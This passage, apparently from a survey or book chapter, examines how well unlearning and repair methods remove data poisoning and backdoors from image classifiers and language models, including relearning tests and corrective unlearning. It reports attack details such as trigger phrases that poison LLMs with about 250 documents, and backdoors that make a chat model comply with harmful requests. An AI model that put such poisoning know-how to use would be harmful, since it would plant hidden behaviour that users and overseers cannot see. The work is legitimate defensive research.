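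More powerful membership tests compare the loss with that of shadow models, which the evaluator trains with and without the example. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) used 90 of them. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) defends tests that need less compute because they generally rank unlearning methods in the same order as the more powerful ones. That may well be true, and it would justify using them to check whether a change to a method helps, but a defender cannot learn from a ranking whether even the best method comes close to retraining.

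Membership tests that take little compute can also disagree with each other. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared 23 unlearning methods and computed five membership scores for each. Each score is the share of deleted photographs that an attack classifies as unseen. One experiment deleted 1,000 photographs of a single CIFAR-10 class. For SalUn, a method that changes only selected weights, the share was 99.3 per cent for an attack based on the model's confidence and zero for one based on whether the model's answers were correct. For the model retrained without the photographs, the shares were 13.7 and 6.6 per cent. If only the confidence score were reported, and a higher score were taken to be better, SalUn's result would look nearly perfect, though it was further from the retrained model's score than the original model's 0.6 per cent was.

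### Why poison might be harder to remove

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. One is that poison may move the weights further than the same number of ordinary examples would, so a method with a fixed budget has to move them further back. They tested this on a linear classifier that used features from a clean ResNet-18, comparing the removal of 384 poisoned examples with that of 384 random ones, and the results supported it. In a separate linear model, they had to delete 3,200 ordinary examples to shift the weights as far as 1,000 poisoned ones had.

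The other explanation is that training on clean data moves the weights in the wrong direction. The experiment fitted a linear regression to 10,000 artificial data points with 1,000 features each, of which only the first 50 vary much. In such a model, each training example pushes the weights in proportion to its own feature values. Clean data therefore hardly moves the weights of the other 950 features, where its values are close to zero, whereas poison can have large values in those features. The training steps on clean data were almost at right angles to the path from the poisoned weights to the retrained ones, so more clean training would hardly have brought the model closer to the retrained one.

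In the extreme case of a linear model whose trigger never occurs in clean data, clean examples would not correct the trigger's weight at all. Some of the results for deep networks fit this. The two methods that weakened the Gaussian trace the most were gradient ascent, which uses the poisoned examples and so can move the weights in the directions that the poison used, and random noise, which moves them in all directions.

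However, Pawelczyk and colleagues demonstrated the direction problem with indiscriminate poison, and gradient descent mostly repaired the damage from that kind of poison in ResNet-18. The two results are compatible, because a deep network may regain its accuracy without its weights returning to where retraining would have put them, but the linear result doesn't predict how the larger model behaves. The artificial data was also built to have empty directions. The experiments make both explanations plausible but don't establish that either is why deep networks keep their poison.

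If distance is the obstacle, more computation should help. Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*. They fine-tuned ResNet-18 on the retained data for up to 25 epochs, a sixth of the original training, with a tuned learning rate, and counted the epochs until the model came within 5 per cent of a retrained one on accuracy, membership inference and the Gaussian score. Examples that had produced large gradients in the original training took longer to unlearn on all three measures. So part of the failure Pawelczyk and colleagues saw may come from the amount of computation and the settings they allowed. The Gaussian test also needs tuning, since it worked better in Sepahvand and colleagues' set-up with a noise variance of 0.062 than with the recommended 0.32.

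### Patch backdoors and flipped labels

Li and colleagues also tested their methods on a patch backdoor, and the results look much better. They used almost the same attack as in the white-square example, but marked 5,000 photographs, a tenth of the training set, and gave each method the full list. Most methods reduced attack success to a low level and kept the model accurate, including SCRUB and SSD, which had failed in the earlier study.

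The poison probably explains part of the difference. One conspicuous patch in 5,000 photographs is a single feature, while Gaussian poison uses a different noise vector for every example. The measure also explains part of it. Li and colleagues counted only how often patched photographs were classified as airplanes, so a model that classifies them as ships would pass. They also left real airplanes in the test set, so their retrained model has an attack success rate of about 10 per cent. A repaired model with a rate well below that must be misclassifying some patched airplanes.

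Five methods still failed. One of them, L-CODEC, produced a model that classified almost every image as an airplane. The other four, FCS, MSG, CT and NIU, were entries in the 2023 unlearning competition. FCS kept the model accurate but left attack success at 35 per cent, and the other three also left it high. Li and colleagues used each method's published settings, so better tuning might have helped. But the competition entries were developed to make a network forget photographs of faces, and they were evidently less suited to removing a backdoor triggered by a patch in the corner of an image.

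How well a method worked also depended on the kind and amount of poison. When Li and colleagues swapped the labels of pairs of classes instead of adding a patch, FCS and NIU were among the most effective methods with 2,500 poisoned photographs. ℓ1-sparsity, which fine-tunes the model while pushing many weights towards zero, left much of the effect of 2,500 swapped labels in place, but gave the best balance of accuracy and removal with 5,000.

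*Position* (2026), a paper on the meaning of "unlearning", argues that poison is a useful test because its effect is indirect. A model can stop reproducing the deleted examples and still show the behaviour it learned from them. Even tests on the deleted examples can miss differences between an unlearned model and a retrained one on almost identical inputs. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) made tiny changes to photographs that a model was supposed to have forgotten. For more than 7 per cent of the deleted CIFAR-10 photographs, the unlearned model still tended to recognise altered versions that a retrained model got wrong.

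## When only part of the poisoned data has been found

Pawelczyk and colleagues gave every method the complete list of poisoned examples. Developers who train on data from the web will rarely have such a list, because they cannot inspect millions of examples closely and attackers try to make poison hard to notice. Goel and colleagues studied the case where a developer has found only some of the poison, and named the task corrective unlearning. They argue that retraining is then no longer the gold standard, and that a defender needs correct outputs rather than a model indistinguishable from a retrained one.

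### Two retrained models

Let P again be all the poisoned data, and let F be the part that the developer has identified. The identified fraction is

α = |F| / |P|.

If the attacker poisoned 500 photographs and the developer has found 50 of them, α is 0.1. Goel and colleagues assume that F is a random sample of P, as it would be if the developer had carefully inspected a random part of the training set.

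"The retrained model" could now mean either of two models. One is A(D ∖ F), which the developer gets by deleting the identified examples and training again. The other is A(D ∖ P), the clean reference model. The two are the same when α is 1. When α is lower, A(D ∖ F) is still trained on the undiscovered poison and may well have the backdoor. This ambiguity does not arise in privacy cases, because the people who ask for deletion specify the data they mean.

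A removal method can therefore satisfy the formal definition of unlearning with F as the forget set and both ε and δ at zero, and still return a backdoored model. The sharding method of Bourtoule and colleagues could do this because it retrains on whatever data remains. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also warns that plain retraining is not the gold standard in this case.

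Goel and colleagues score a method on two kinds of accuracy. The first, corrected accuracy, is the share of affected inputs to which the model gives their true label. For a backdoor, the affected inputs are those that contain the trigger, so a repaired model that labels marked photographs as ships would have low corrected accuracy. The second is accuracy on all other inputs.

### How much of the poison retraining needs

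The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and PCam, a set of lymph-node scans labeled cancerous or healthy. In the backdoor attack, a few white pixels in the bottom-right corner triggered a prediction of the first class. A second attack used no trigger and swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs in CIFAR-10, and of half the maples and half the oaks in CIFAR-100. Goel and colleagues ran each method at ten values of α, from 0.1 to 1, with three seeds.

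When 500 of the CIFAR photographs (1 per cent) were poisoned, retraining on D ∖ F did not improve results on triggered photographs when the developer knew less than 80 per cent of the poisoned ones. Even at 80 per cent, with only 100 poisoned photographs left among almost 50,000, retraining did not remove the backdoor. By contrast, results on the swapped labels improved steadily as α rose.

In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) attribute the contrast to how much the corrupted examples have in common. All the poisoned photographs share one patch and one label, so a model can learn the rule from a few of them and apply it to every new photograph with the patch. Random labelling mistakes follow no rule, so a model can only memorise them one by one, and any left in the data do little harm to how it labels other photographs. Swapped cat and dog labels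 fall somewhere in between.

If a defender has found all the poisoned data, retraining without it always works, and the only obstacle is the computing power required. If the defender has found only a subset F, more computing power does not help unless the method can infer from F what the rest of the poison looks like. Goel and colleagues cite learning theory results suggesting that this may be impossible when F is small and the manipulation is subtle.

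Deleting data can even make a backdoor stronger, and some attacks rely on this. In *ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025), average attack success on CIFAR-10 rose from 17.89 to 99.31 per cent after exact unlearning of examples the attacker had chosen. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025), deleting only unaltered examples strengthened a weak backdoor. In both cases, correctly retraining on the remaining data would not produce a clean model, and a repaired model that matched the retrained model would be dangerous.

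### Why one method needed only a tenth

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), described in the previous section, restored most of the corrected accuracy on triggered CIFAR photographs with only 10 per cent of the poison known. SSD does no further training, so the model can't relearn the trigger from the undiscovered poison. That poison is still included when SSD compares how much each weight matters for F and for the training data as a whole, but a few hundred poisoned photographs hardly affect an average over 50,000.

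SSD lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by an average of 8.94 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.25 on CIFAR-100, and it failed to remove the effect of the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues examined the weights to find out why. A few weights mattered up to about 800 times as much for the identified backdoor examples as for the rest of the data, while no weight reached 200 times for the swapped labels. This suggests that the confusion from the swapped labels was spread over too many weights for SSD to isolate.

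On PCam, SSD again worked when little of the poisoned data was known, and retraining again needed most of it to be known. SCRUB also did well, although it had done poorly against the CIFAR backdoors. PCam has only two classes, so a model that SCRUB pushes away from the wrong answer must give the right one, whereas with ten classes it could give another wrong answer. Good results on a two-class task are therefore weak evidence that a method restores correct behaviour in general.

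### Later methods for incomplete lists

*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) reduced the damage that SSD does to the model by changing how it estimates each weight's importance and by using a better rule for when to stop. It shrinks more and more weights until the model gives the attacker's label to only a fifth as many identified examples as before. Goel and colleagues had chosen settings partly by how many identified examples changed class. But about a tenth of the poisoned CIFAR-10 photographs already showed airplanes, the attacker's target, and the model's answer on those can be changed only by damaging it.

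The table gives averages over CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 0.2, 1 or 2 per cent of the data poisoned. "Healed" is the share of triggered test photographs given their true label, scaled so that A(D ∖ P) scores 100.

| Method | Healed, α from 0.1 to 1 | Change in clean accuracy (points) | Healed, one poisoned example known |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 18.2% | 0 | 18.2% |
| Retraining without F | 40.7% | +0.04 | 19.5% |
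| SSD | 83.4% | −5.68 | 18.2% |
| Potion | 93.7% | −1.41 | 68.0% |

The result from a single known example is strong, but it varied widely between settings. Potion did less well against harder attacks, healing 80.8 per cent when the trigger was a faint wave pattern over the whole image and 70.8 per cent for a patch on ImageNet. Schoepf and colleagues left out swapped labels because such examples share no feature that a method could remove.

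The later REM paper tested that omission. It averaged results over patch backdoors, swapped classes and random labelling mistakes, and over ten values of α. After Potion, models gave the true label for 49.4 per cent of the corrupted photographs, and their clean accuracy fell to 53.1 per cent. The corresponding figures were 53.6 and 90.5 per cent for retraining without F, and 81.2 and 90.5 per cent for REM. REM first makes the model unlearn F and adds new neurons to it. It then trains on all the data again, but sends every example in F through the same group of new neurons. This group learns the corruption, and should learn the undiscovered poison too. REM then discards the new neurons.

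A defender may not have any of the training data. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that the defender can reproduce the trigger on some new images. Its method, CUTS, fine-tunes the backdoored model on these images to strengthen the backdoor, records how the weights move, and moves the original weights in the opposite direction. It stops once attack success on the new images is 1 per cent or less. The main score multiplies clean accuracy by the share of triggered images that do not receive the attacker's label. On CLIP, a large pre-trained image model, CUTS averaged 90.3, compared with 94.5 for a model trained only on the clean data and 54.5 for Potion. With 10 or 20 per cent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Potion reduced the model's accuracy to chance, although its designers had tested it on that dataset only up to 2 per cent.

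Mozafari and colleagues define success as predictions close to those of A(D ∖ P), which again makes the never-backdoored model the standard. Their score is a much weaker test than their definition. The invented "ship" model from the first section, with 93 per cent clean accuracy and 0.4 per cent attack success, would score 92.6. The definition also has a weakness. It averages over clean and poisoned inputs in the proportions of the training data, so with 2 per cent poison, triggered inputs make up only a fiftieth of the average.

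### Finding the examples that matter

While all these methods start from known poison, *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from a single image that the finished model misclassified. Developers often learn of an attack from such an error. The method estimates how strongly each training example influenced that output. It then blurs, rotates or recolours the image, pairs it with a random label and estimates the influences again. The influence of poisoned examples drops under nearly every such change, while that of clean examples shows no consistent pattern. The developer deletes the examples whose influence drops consistently and retrains the model.

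This brought attack success below 5 per cent in all six combinations of three attacks and two datasets, while the next best methods did so in three. But only 2.1 to 37.3 per cent of the deleted examples were poisoned. For the patch attack on CIFAR-10, those rates imply that the developer deleted roughly 2,800 photographs, fewer than 500 of which were poisoned. Retraining without the clean examples deleted by mistake reduced accuracy only slightly, but SSD and SCRUB reduced it more. A method that needs only a short list of poisoned examples may therefore still need that list to be accurate.

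The outcome depends on more than the fraction α. An invisible pattern spread over the whole image survived unless the developer removed nearly all the poisoned examples. With the targeted attack that Pawelczyk and colleagues had used, Δ-Influence found only 19.4 per cent of the poison on CIFAR-10, yet attack success fell to zero after retraining. When Li and colleagues removed the other 80.6 per cent instead, the attack still succeeded every time. They conclude that a few examples caused nearly all of the attack's effect. That seems likely, but removing the smaller set apparently also meant removing more than 2,800 clean photographs flagged by mistake, which could itself have weakened the attack.

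### Correct outputs or a match with a clean model

One part of Goel and colleagues' objection to indistinguishability is that A(D ∖ F) is the wrong model to match. They are right, but A(D ∖ P) can still serve as a standard. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. They define untraining as aiming to match a model retrained without the given examples, and unlearning as aiming to match a model trained without any example of the behaviour, including those the developer has not found. They admit that a partial list of examples does not settle what the behaviour is. If every identified photograph shows a frog with a white square, the attacker may have targeted only frogs, or anything with a white square.

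The more basic part of the objection would remain even if the developer found all the poison. Privacy law may require removing every trace of a person's data, but nobody owes an attacker that protection. A defender wants the model to give right answers on the affected inputs, and even a clean model sometimes gets them wrong. In Chapagain and colleagues' test, the retrained Llama 2 misclassified a fifth of the triggered reviews. A repaired model that classified all of them correctly would fail a strict comparison with the retrained one, though users would have no reason to complain. Goel and colleagues therefore ask for methods with guarantees on the two accuracies rather than on distributions.

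The best argument for requiring a match with a clean model is that it also covers side effects nobody thought to list. Measuring corrected accuracy requires knowing which inputs the attack affects and what the right outputs are. Goel and colleagues concede that the affected inputs can be hard to identify, for instance when the attacker hides the real target. A clean model supplies an expected output for any input, so an evaluator can run it and the corrected model on a large unlabelled collection and examine where they disagree. When CUTS corrected a model trained on randomly mislabelled photographs, it also changed some predictions on clean photographs, many of them unusual or ambiguous. A few such changes would barely affect overall accuracy.

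Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024), in *RESTOR*, made a similar comparison with language models. They trained a model on documents containing false statements about 50 famous people, applied unlearning methods, and checked 1,051 facts against the model from before that training. Gradient ascent made the model forget the false statements but mostly failed to restore its original knowledge. Negative preference optimization usually did restore it, although it had overshot on the triggered film reviews. Earlier benchmarks, which measured only forgetting and general ability, had rated the two kinds of method about equally. The experiment is good evidence that removing the false answers is not enough. It does not favour matching the original model over correctness as a standard, because the questions had known answers and a test of correctness would also have exposed the difference.

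In practice, the two goals are closer than the argument suggests. Goel and colleagues use the accuracy of A(D ∖ P) as the target, and so does Potion's scale.

Correctness is the better goal for a defender who has a classifier and knows the trigger. The defender cannot train A(D ∖ P), because part of P is still unknown, but can add the trigger to correctly labelled photographs and count the right answers. Correctness is also better when the clean model's own behaviour is undesirable, as with the language model that complied with 18 per cent of harmful requests without any trigger. Matching the clean model is more useful to researchers who planted the poison themselves and want to know everything a removal method changes. It also suits models that write free text, where many prompts have no single correct answer to count.

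## Retraining the backdoor with a few examples

A repaired model may classify every triggered photograph correctly and still be only a few training steps from regaining the backdoor. An evaluator can't detect this by checking the model's current answers for correctness or by comparing them with a clean model's. Min and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) therefore fine-tuned repaired models on a handful of poisoned images to see how easily the backdoor came back, and did the same to a clean model. This test still uses the never-backdoored model as the standard, but it compares how the models respond to further training.

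### Results for repaired and clean models

The main experiments trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with one of four attacks poisoning 5 per cent of the training images. BadNets puts a 3×3-pixel checkerboard in a corner of the image. Blended mixes faint noise into the whole image, and SSBA adds a different invisible pattern to each image. LC marks only images that already belong to the attacker's target class, so their labels are correct.

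Min and colleagues repaired the backdoored models with five removal methods. ANP prunes neurons, while I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST fine-tune the model on clean images. BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger, then also trains the model on correctly labeled images that contain the reconstruction.

For the relearning test, they assembled 1,000 training images, nearly all clean so that the model would stay accurate. The set contained five poisoned images for BadNets, one for Blended, ten for SSBA and two for LC, compared with the 2,500 used to create the original backdoor. They fine-tuned each model on this set for five epochs and measured attack success again.

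| Attack success (%) | Before, average | BadNets, after | Blended, after | SSBA, after | LC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.7 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| ANP | 1.5 | 100 | 54.9 | 82.7 | 97.9 |
| I-BAU | 2.9 | 100 | 100 | 94.0 | 99.3 |
| FT-SAM | 3.0 | 100 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 97.9 |
| FST | 0.7 | 100 | 99.9 | 85.5 | 90.4 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5 | 100 | 99.8 | 68.6 | 100 |
| Exact purification | 1.3 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
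| Path-Aware Minimization | 2.2 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 8.3 |

Before retraining, FST had the same average attack success as the clean model. After five epochs of retraining, attack success was 94 per cent for FST and 2.7 per cent for the clean model. Averaged over several networks and poison rates, attack success rose by about 82 percentage points for ANP and 85 for FST, both of which are among the best methods by the usual measures.

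The backdoor did not always return. When only 1 per cent of the training data was poisoned, Blended's attack success on the ANP-repaired model stayed at 0.8 per cent, below the clean model's 2.8 per cent. In ResNet-50, a larger network, retraining on LC images after FT-SAM restored attack success to only 18 per cent, though this was still four times the clean model's rate.

Exact purification assumes that the defender knows the trigger. The defender adds it to a tenth of a set of clean images, keeps the correct labels and fine-tunes the model on the set for 20 epochs. Average attack success was 1.34 per cent after this repair and 2.22 per cent after the relearning test. So a backdoored network can become as hard to backdoor again as a clean one, without retraining from scratch. Few defenders know the trigger, but Mozafari and colleagues assume a defender who can add it to new images and could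 therefore use this method. BTI-DBF does something similar with an approximate trigger that it reconstructs. This evidently hid the backdoor without removing it, since the models relearned it almost completely for three of the four attacks.

### The path between backdoored and repaired weights

To find out why exact purification held up better, Min and colleagues examined models that lie between the backdoored model and a repaired one. Let W₀ be the backdoored weights and W₁ the repaired weights. The models on the straight line between them have the weights

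W(t) = (1 − t)·W₀ + t·W₁.

The interpolated model is the backdoored model at t = 0 and the repaired model at t = 1. At t = 0.5, each weight is the average of its values in those two models. The intermediate models classify clean images almost as well as the backdoored and repaired models, so an evaluator can track how the backdoor changes along the line between them.

With the ordinary removal methods, attack success typically exceeded 20 per cent once t fell below 0.5. With exact purification, it was at most 2 per cent at that point and stayed low until t fell below 0.2, where more than four-fifths of the mixture comes from the backdoored model. Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary methods stop too early. They move the weights just far enough for attack success to drop, and a little fine-tuning moves them back.

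This explanation is plausible, but the interpolation alone does not establish it, because fine-tuning may not follow the straight line. The analysis also measures how far a repaired model is from the backdoored model, not how close it is to a clean one. A stronger test is to move a model further along the line and check whether it then resists relearning.

Path-Aware Minimization, or PAM, does this. It starts from the backdoored model and trains on clean images and on images with BTI-DBF's reconstructed trigger, all with their true labels. Ordinary training would compute the gradient of the loss at the current weights W. PAM computes it at a point V, a distance ρ back towards the backdoored model:

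V = W + ρ·(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖,

and then uses that gradient to update W:

W ← W − η·∇L(V),

where η is the learning rate and L the loss. The backdoor is stronger at V than at W, so the model at V makes more mistakes on triggered images. Training therefore still has errors to correct when W itself already gives the right answers, and W continues to move away from W₀.

After the relearning test, average attack success was 4.55 per cent for PAM, compared with 92 per cent for BTI-DBF, which uses the same reconstructed triggers. When FT-SAM was combined with those triggers, attack success returned to at least 92 per cent for every attack. Like PAM, FT-SAM computes its gradients at a point away from the current weights, but that point is not in the direction of the backdoored model. FT-SAM's failure makes it more likely that the direction matters, which supports Min and colleagues' explanation.

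PAM didn't always match the clean model. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, its average attack success after relearning was 7.48 per cent, compared with about 1.4 per cent for the clean model. PAM also reduces accuracy somewhat. Against the Blended attack, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered attack success after relearning from 33.29 to 0.30 per cent, but it also lowered the repaired model's clean accuracy from 94.03 to 91.99 per cent. A defender without the trigger cannot measure the drop in attack success. Min and colleagues suggest choosing ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a set level, such as 92 per cent.

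### A clean model can learn the backdoor too

The relearning test retrains a model on a few poisoned examples and takes a quick return of the backdoor to mean that the original was not fully removed. This inference is valid only if the examples are too few to teach the backdoor to a clean model, since backdoored models learn their backdoors from poisoned data in the first place. Min and colleagues chose their number of examples with this in mind. They used five BadNets images and report that ten would already raise a clean model's attack success considerably.

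The contrast between 100 and 0.2 per cent on BadNets is therefore real, but its size depends on the number of poisoned images used in retraining, and it would have been smaller with ten. Testing with only one number of images also doesn't show how much of the backdoor was left. If one repaired model needed one poisoned image to relearn the backdoor and another needed four, both would fail in the same way when retrained with five.

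The test is also more useful as a diagnosis than as a model of a realistic attack. If the backdoor returns quickly, that shows the removal method left something behind. But an attacker who can slip five poisoned images into a company's fine-tuning data can probably slip in 20, which might be enough to backdoor a clean model as well.

An earlier experiment used much more poisoned data. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, repaired a CIFAR-10 classifier by fine-tuning it with alternating high and low learning rates, which cut the attack success of BadNets from 95.4 to 7.3 per cent. When they then trained the model on data with 10 per cent poison, attack success returned to 93.5 per cent within two epochs. The original clean model needed seven epochs to reach a similar level. With so much poison, both models learned the backdoor, so an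 evaluator who first compared them after ten epochs would have seen no difference.

The number of poisoned documents that a clean language model can withstand is small compared with the size of its training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They tried to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase by adding 100, 250 or 500 documents in which the phrase precedes random text. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

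Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, to comply with harmful requests when three Latin-sounding words followed the request. Attack success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and hardly changed when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Because these models started without the backdoor, the experiments amount to the half of a relearning test that is run on a clean model. They also suggest that evaluators should report the number of poisoned examples used in retraining, because readers cannot tell from a figure such as "less than 1 per cent of the original poison" whether the same examples would have backdoored a clean model.

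### Comparing relearning curves

A better test is to fine-tune both models on varying numbers of poisoned examples and compare how attack success rises. Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a clean model and three repaired models, A, B and C, on sets of 1,000 images that contain different numbers of poisoned images, resetting each model to its original weights before each run.

| Poisoned images (invented figures) | Clean | A | B | C |
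|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 35% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 2% | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| 10 | 30% | 100% | 40% | 3% |
| 20 | 85% | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 100% | 99% | 60% |

One way to summarise a curve is N₅₀, the number of poisoned images at which attack success reaches 50 per cent. The clean model goes from 30 per cent at ten images to 85 per cent at 20. A straight line between those points crosses 50 per cent at

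10 + 10 × (50 − 30)/(85 − 30) ≈ 13.6 images.

The same calculation gives about 2.8 images for A, 12 for B and 44 for C, which are 0.2, 0.9 and 3.2 times the clean model's figure. Much of A's backdoor has probably survived, because A needs only a fifth as much poison as the clean model. Whether B differs from a clean model depends on how much clean models vary. If other clean models trained with different seeds had N₅₀ between 11 and 17, B would be within the normal range.

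Without a clean model for comparison, an evaluator who tested B with 20 poisoned images would see attack success jump from 1 to 90 per cent and conclude that the repair had failed. With 50 images, the evaluator could barely tell A and B apart. A test with five images clearly separates A from the clean model, but B and C give almost the same result as the clean model.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured such curves in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, but left out the clean model. They worked with LLaVA-1.5-7B, which describes images in words. The backdoor made it write "you have been hacked lol" when an image contained the trigger. Their removal method, OrthoPurify, removes the directions of weight change from fine-tuning that a short clean fine-tuning run doesn't share. It reduced attack success to zero.

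Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the repaired models on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. Attack success was high again with as few as 50 examples in models repaired by two pruning methods, but rose substantially more slowly in those repaired by OrthoPurify. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that an attacker has to rebuild the backdoor from scratch after OrthoPurify. The curves do show that OrthoPurify did better than the pruning methods, one of which had left attack success at about 60 per cent on BadNets even before this fine-tuning. But measuring how fast the backdoor develops from scratch would require fine-tuning a never-backdoored LLaVA on the same examples, and they had already trained such a model for another experiment. The original backdoor had taken 300 poisoned examples, so a clean model would probably have learned it too with 500.

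### What the two models must have in common

A fair comparison needs the same clean images in both fine-tuning sets, as well as the same poison. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits. The poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, all labelled 7, and the training data also included correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. When they added the patch to test images of those four digits, the network classified 9.8 per cent of them as 7s. They then added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, and the figure rose to 60.5 per cent.

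Their explanation is that the poisoned images alone don't show what the label depends on. The network could learn that these digits are 7s, or that the patch means 7. Clean images of the same digits show that the digits aren't 7s, so the network learns that the patch means 7. The effect can be large in language models too. After training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone, Qwen3-8B never answered in German. After training on the same examples plus 100,000 clean ones, it answered in German to 72 per cent of the prompts that contained the trigger.

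In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues matched every poisoned request with a harmful request that had no trigger and that the model was to refuse. The necessary contrast was therefore always present, which probably explains why they found that the amount of clean data hardly matters. A relearning test that fine-tunes on poisoned examples alone could be misleading. A clean model might fail to learn the backdoor because it sees no contrasting examples, while a repaired model that still links the trigger to the label might not need them. The gap between the two models would then partly reflect the choice of clean data.

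Souly and colleagues found that a model needed more poisoned examples to learn a backdoor when many of them were in the same batch, the group of examples used for a single weight update. They suspect that learning a backdoor takes a certain number of successive updates. The two models should therefore receive the same examples in the same batches.

The models' histories are harder to match. In Min and colleagues' test, the clean model had not gone through a removal method. If pruning or fine-tuning made any network learn new patterns faster, a repaired model could relearn the backdoor quickly even if none of it was left. The never-poisoned twin that Xu and colleagues used to measure lost accuracy would settle this. If the twin went through the same removal method and then learned the backdoor as fast as the repaired model, the method would be responsible for the speed.

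The settings of the original training can affect how a clean model responds to fine-tuning. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, three methods based on fine-tuning raised a never-poisoned model's accuracy by an average of 1.84 points if the learning rate had stayed constant during the original training, but lowered it by 0.78 points if the rate had gradually fallen. The learning-rate schedule might also affect how a clean model responds to a relearning test.

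The most likely explanation for Min and colleagues' results is still that parts of the backdoor remained. The backdoor returned quickly after five quite different removal methods, but not after exact purification, which also fine-tunes the network. Teaching the repaired model a new trigger would be an additional check that takes little compute. If it learned the new trigger no faster than a clean model does, but the old one much faster, a general readiness to learn could not explain the quick return.

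### When a repaired model resists better than a clean one

Model C in the example needs more than three times as much poison as the clean model. A two-sided standard requires repaired and clean models to respond alike, so C fails, as does A. A one-sided standard requires only that a repaired model not relearn the backdoor more easily than a clean model learns it, so C passes.

Something like C occurs in the real results. On Blended, attack success after relearning was 8.12 per cent for the clean model, 4.93 per cent for exact purification and 2.69 per cent for PAM. Averaged over the attacks, exact purification ended below the clean model in four of the five CIFAR-10 settings. Most of these differences are less than one percentage point, too small to mean much with three seeds per setting. The direction makes sense, though, because exact purification has trained the network on many images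 in which the trigger made no difference to the label, and a few poisoned images have to outweigh them, whereas a clean model has never seen the trigger.

The formal definition of unlearning is two-sided, so a removal method can fail because too few of its repaired models can be backdoored again. Let R be the set of models that reach 50 per cent attack success after fine-tuning on 20 poisoned images, and suppose that every clean model is in R. With ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, the second inequality requires at least e^(−0.1), or about 90 per cent, of the repaired models to be in R too. Defenders have no reason to want this. The first inequality requires only that repaired models not relearn the backdoor much more often than clean ones.

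A one-sided standard can also be too easy to satisfy. A network that no longer responds to training would pass because it could not relearn the backdoor, but it would be useless to anyone who wanted to adapt it to a new task. Evaluators should therefore check that the repaired model has kept its accuracy and learns harmless new tasks about as fast as a clean model. PAM's models averaged 92.7 per cent clean accuracy in the main experiment, compared with 95.1 per cent for the clean model. This lower accuracy is a drawback, even if the extra resistance to relearning the backdoor is an advantage.

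Resistance may also be limited to the original trigger. Exact purification teaches the network to ignore that trigger, but a patch of another colour or in another corner might still activate part of the backdoor. A relearning test with the original patch would not detect this. Min and colleagues showed that small changes to triggered images can reactivate the backdoor without fine-tuning in models repaired by ordinary methods.

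*Backdoor Defense via Boundary Reconstruction* (2025) attributes the easy return of backdoors to what it calls label transferability and residual shortcuts, where a shortcut is the learned link from trigger to label. Its method adds a "shadow" class to the classifier, trains the network to put poisoned images into it, and then prunes that class. This is meant to separate poisoned images from the ordinary classes and remove the shortcut along with the shadow class. The paper reports particularly strong resistance to a second injection of the backdoor.

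A model repaired in this way could be easy to distinguish from a clean model, because no clean model has learned to put triggered images in a separate class. This difference isn't necessarily dangerous. But once the extra class is removed, the model assigns a triggered image to whichever remaining class has the highest score, and a relearning test would not show whether that class is correct.

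## Searching for inputs that bring the backdoor back

An attacker who cannot fine-tune a repaired model may still be able to alter the trigger. Two papers at NeurIPS 2024 searched for alterations that bring the backdoor back, and both restored the attacker's label on most triggered images. However, similar searches also succeed against models that never had a backdoor, so a successful search is not in itself evidence that a removal method failed.

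Ordinary classifiers have adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, deliberately computed change that makes the model give a wrong answer. Some of these changes look like backdoor triggers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes patches that consistently cause misclassification in image classifiers trained on clean data, and similar triggers in a clean language model.

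### Altering the trigger

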